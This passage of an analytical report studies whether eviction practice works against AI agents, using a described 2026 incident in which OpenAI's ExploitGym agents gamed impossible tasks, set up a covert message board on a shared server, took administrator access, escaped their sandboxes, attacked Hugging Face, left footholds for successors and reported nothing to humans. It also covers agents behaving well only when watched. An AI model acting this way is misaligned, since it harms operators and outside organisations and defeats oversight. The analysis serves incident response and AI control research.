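The 30% is an assumption, although close to the 32% of fresh agents that cheated in Vaid's experiment. If the model or task causes misbehaviour in 5% of runs, five clean runs lower the probability only to about 45%. An operator worried about rare faults needs many more runs.

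The runs also have to recreate the original situation, including the tools, permissions and difficulty of the task. A fresh instance with an easy task may behave well whatever caused the original misbehaviour. If the misbehaviour recurs, the operator can test whether the model or the task is responsible by changing one and keeping the other.

This test can fail if the agent behaves well when watched. Suppose a faulty model would recognise all the fresh runs as tests and misbehave in only 1% of them. Clean runs are then equally likely under both explanations, so the probability that the model is at fault stays at 50% however many the operator observes. If the model would recognise half of the tests, five clean runs lower the probability only to about 31%. A bad run is then still strong evidence of a shared fault, but clean runs may not rule one out.

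The shutdown experiments give some evidence that models can behave this way. One scenario compared runs in which the model believed it was being watched with runs in which it didn't. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports that in OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the rate of behaving properly only when watched rose from 0.7% after the first stage of fine-tuning to 5% in the final version. These rates are low, come from one small model, and concern protecting another agent, so they don't show how often a successor would hide a fault.

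Researchers can make tests harder, but not impossible, to recognise. Das and colleagues had language models check each scenario for signs that it was a test, and discarded runs in which the agent's private reasoning mentioned being tested. They acknowledge that an agent may recognise a test without writing that down. Operators should therefore also look at a successor's ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

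### Intruder groups that come back

Evicted intruders also return, which is why CISA asked for continued monitoring after SolarWinds. An evicted group may keep the same goal, such as obtaining an agency's email, and its members cooperate far more reliably than instances of a model do. The fourth premise may therefore seem no more accurate for intruders than for agents.

But the premise concerns the next legitimate user of the system. A returning intruder has to find another way in, so replacing passwords and fixing the original flaw makes that harder. The operator, however, lets a successor instance in on purpose and gives it working credentials, so monitoring the network for strangers would miss it. A closer human case is an employer that dismisses a salesperson for faking orders and then hires someone else on the same commission scheme.

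The objection does show that monitoring after an eviction is worth copying, and OpenAI's agents got through again after the company rebuilt its server. For agents, monitoring has to cover what authorised instances do with their access. An operator also has more ways to influence a successor's goals than a security team has to influence an intruder's. It can rewrite the task, choose another model, edit the notes and test many fresh instances before giving any of them access to a live system.

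## OpenAI's July 2026 rebuild and the return of its agents

During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents were outside intruders at Hugging Face, which removed them with an ordinary eviction. At OpenAI they were authorised workloads taking a hacking test that OpenAI had set. OpenAI responded to their first break-in much as it would have responded to an intruder's, and then restarted the test. New runs reached the internet within two days of the rebuild. The incident can therefore be used to test all four premises on largely the same agents, both as intruders and as authorised workloads.

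### The test and the shared server

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can attack software through a particular flaw. Each agent has its own sandbox, a target program and a piece of data to retrieve from it. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be attacked through the specified flaw, so many agents were unintentionally given an impossible task. OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure everything the models could do.

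The agents worked in separate sandboxes and had no direct internet access. They installed software from Artifactory, a shared package server that OpenAI ran in its research environment and that could fetch files from outside. OpenAI gave many of the agents the same credential for the server.

In May, agents in training began leaving notes on the server. One needed a file it could not reach and reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, so it wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Others found such notes and added their own, until the server held an improvised message board. They used the credential they had been given and did not need to exploit a flaw. Later that month, agents also gained internet access through the server. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about the same time.

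### The rebuild of July 5 and 6

On June 26, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator access to the server. They created two administrator accounts and installed extensions that gave them lasting control. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

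The agents' traffic made the server unavailable late on July 4. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account, the extensions and altered settings. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was online by 01:16 UTC on July 6, less than six hours after responders opened a security incident. It started empty, without the old messages. OpenAI stopped giving new runs the shared credential, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, and restricted the requests agents could make.

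This followed most of the eviction sequence, but the responders did not fully know how the agents had been using the server. The incident response leaders did not yet know that a message board existed or understand why it mattered, although on-call staff had seen it eight days earlier.

The rebuild seemed to work at first. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the server failed, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests the next day. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet through a separate, previously unknown flaw. By that afternoon they had a message board again.

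An agent with an impossible task started the main board at about 23:00 that evening. It had noticed other agents using the server, and it posted a request for ideas. According to Wijk and colleagues, it did not know that other agents had started a different board several hours earlier. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, the board's roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

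Two boards started separately on the same day, so the return was probably not a fluke. The number of runs also made it likely. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only one of them had to think of leaving a message where others would find it. Suppose that 20,000 agents each have a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 0.86$$

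The other agents only have to find the board, so a reset can fail even if almost every successor would have behaved well on its own.

### How Hugging Face removed the agents

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had obtained by cheating. They hoped to find out how the scorer worked from material stored there. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, so they could have passed by submitting them.

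About 700 agents joined the attack. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a standard eviction. The company closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, removed its foothold from the affected systems and rebuilt the compromised machines. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what could run on its clusters and improved its alerts. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days.

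The agents had also been working from a customer's sandbox at Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face contacted Modal to have them locked out. Cleaning up only Hugging Face's own machines would have left that access in place.

When Hugging Face published its account on July 16, it did not know which model the agents ran on. It could still evict them, because a network's owner can revoke a stolen credential without knowing why the intruder came.

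The agents' transcripts support OpenAI's account that it cut them off on July 13. One agent posted on the message board that its credential no longer worked, and another considered creating a new one but decided to wait. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face also happened on July 13, although other agents kept running at OpenAI for almost another week.

The eviction may have been easier than this suggests, because activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents had stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators could not establish why, but thought that something outside the agents had probably ended their runs.

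### A different model and the July 20 clean-up

Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's rebuilt server on July 13, and OpenAI did not respond until an alert six days later. On July 19, agents in a separate run found key material and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator access. These agents ran on a different internal model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI notes that they could create new administrator credentials as needed, so they did not have to keep a hidden program running. Deleting their accounts would not have removed their access while the server still accepted the key.

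Nobody had tried to remove the agents between July 13 and July 19, so this was not a failed eviction. But it does show that something one agent leaves behind can save a successor most of the work of breaking in, even if the successor runs on another model. Wijk and colleagues also found that a later group of agents rediscovered the message board after July 13 and adopted the first group's method of proving who had written a message.

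Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs on the evening of July 19. Early on July 20, they terminated six pods (groups of containers that run together) that agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had added. OpenAI then began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage.

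During this work, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, which led OpenAI to realise that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its data.

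OpenAI went much further this time than it had two weeks before.

| | July 5–7 | From July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Package server | Rebuilt it and returned it to service | Removed it from the environment where agents run |
| Network | Restricted requests to the server | Blocked all outbound traffic at first |
| Test | Resumed it | Blocked it from running |
| Main model involved | Kept using it | Shut it down and locked its weights |

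OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work involving this family of internal models and locked the weights. On July 29 it found another version from the same family still in light use and shut that down too, which shows that even withdrawing a model requires a complete list of where it runs.

The July 20 response included an eviction, but it also removed the task, the shared server and the model. Because OpenAI made all these changes within days, nobody can tell which were necessary. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, staff might have stopped the test after the June 27 alert, before the first rebuild was needed.

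### The four premises in the two positions

| Premise | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The evicted party has no right to anything it holds | True | True of the administrator accounts, but not of ordinary access to the server |
| What survives was planted to survive | A reasonable assumption | Partly true |
| Removal is rare | True of an eviction on this scale | False, because runs start and stop all the time |
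| The next user does not share the evicted party's aims | True of staff and customers | False of many new runs |

The first premise affected what access each company could remove. Hugging Face had no reason to leave the agents any access. OpenAI had given its agents access to the package server, and they misused it, but the next runs still needed to install software. Responders could have shut the agents out of the server completely on July 5 only by stopping that work or finding another way to supply the software. They shut the agents out after July 20, when stopping the test had become more important than continuing it.

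The second premise is closer to true here than for ordinary leftovers. Agents had deliberately set up the administrator accounts and extensions from June, which gave them lasting control. Some agents also wrote scripts to report to the message board after their own runs had ended, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Waves of resets sometimes returned agents' containers to an earlier state, and agents apparently began saving notes on the board so the notes would survive. After one reset, an agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

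These agents planned for resets and the end of a run, so an investigator would have been right to look for deliberate footholds. The agents were usually trying to pass the test or help others pass it. OpenAI does not say whether the earlier agents left the July 13 key material for other agents to use or failed to remove it.

Removal was also routine at OpenAI. Runs ended when they finished or used up their budgets, and many ended together on July 12. Agents still gained administrator access to the server the next day. Ending many instances did little to protect the server because the remaining ones could reach it.

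The fourth premise failed most clearly. The runs that started on July 7 used the same test as the runs before the rebuild, including its impossible tasks, and many used the same model. Most of the agents that joined the attack seem to have mainly wanted to understand the scorer or find solutions. Both motives came from the test, so agents in a new run could have them without knowing or caring about any earlier run.

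A legitimate user who finds a backdoor after an eviction would normally report it, but these agents did not. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the cheating or the attack, and found between three and six, none of which tried to. Some agents recognised that the activity was wrong, and one refused to join the attack because it was malicious. But an operator could not have relied on the new runs to report what the old ones had left.

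### Whether the rebuild simply missed a flaw

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's eviction was incomplete. Its responders closed the flaw they had found, but the agents used another, as a human intruder could have. CISA warns defenders to learn the full extent of a breach before removing anything, but OpenAI put a rebuilt server into service within hours. On this view, the incident is a familiar security failure and provides little evidence about whether agents differ from intruders.

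Horatau, a security engineer, makes a broader version of this argument in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026). Horatau points out that OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but let all of them reach a shared component with network access. Designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that someone will eventually break out, so they add further barriers to limit the damage. OpenAI did not make that assumption, even though it was testing models' ability to break into systems.

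The agents reached the internet on July 8 through a flaw that OpenAI had missed. If OpenAI had fixed it, those agents would have needed another way out. They might have found one, since agents discovered several previously unknown flaws in the same software that summer. An operator who fixes flaws one at a time may not keep up with thousands of agents that are good at finding them.

The message board could have returned even if responders had repaired every flaw in the server, including the one they missed. Agents could post on the main board with the minimal permissions they needed to install software, and the server was not designed to keep its users' activity apart. Agents later used the board to share the credentials and methods with which they attacked Hugging Face.

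The new runs were in a position to use the missed flaw because OpenAI itself had let them use the server. It also gave many of them a task that they could pass only by cheating. The escape required both a flaw and agents with a reason to look for one, so OpenAI could probably have prevented it on July 8 by removing either.

Horatau's argument covers more of the evidence, because separating the agents properly would also have dealt with the message board. If each run had used its own copy of the package server, with no route to the internet, agents could not have left messages there for others. A good eviction team might well have recommended this. But responders thinking only about keeping an intruder out could easily have overlooked it, because it limits what authorised users can do to one another.

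### Training, safeguards and other unusual conditions

Some of the agents that started exchanging messages again on July 8 had been trained while the first message board existed. The rebuild erased the old messages, but it could not undo any effect they had on the model's weights. OpenAI found that training had occasionally rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. The model may therefore have kept the habit of communicating this way even though the messages were erased.

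A model without that training might also have rebuilt the board, since the agents that started the first one in May had no earlier board to learn from. But the training probably made the return more likely or faster. An operator who never trains a model on its agents' work would not face this problem.

The missing safeguards also mattered. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product. This could cut the rate at which they compromised systems outside the task to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler instructions used for testing research models. An ordinary business using Codex would therefore expect far fewer agents to behave this way.

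The impossible tasks were another unusual condition. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI had removed them before restarting on July 7, the agents in many of the new runs would have had much less reason to look for help.

The evidence about the agents' reasoning is also incomplete. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and some of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. They found no case in which it lied about what it had read, but were not confident they would have noticed. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, though the investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

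They saw only one transcript from before the rebuild and none from the July 19 break-in, so the comparison between the agents OpenAI removed and their replacements is based mainly on OpenAI's own account.
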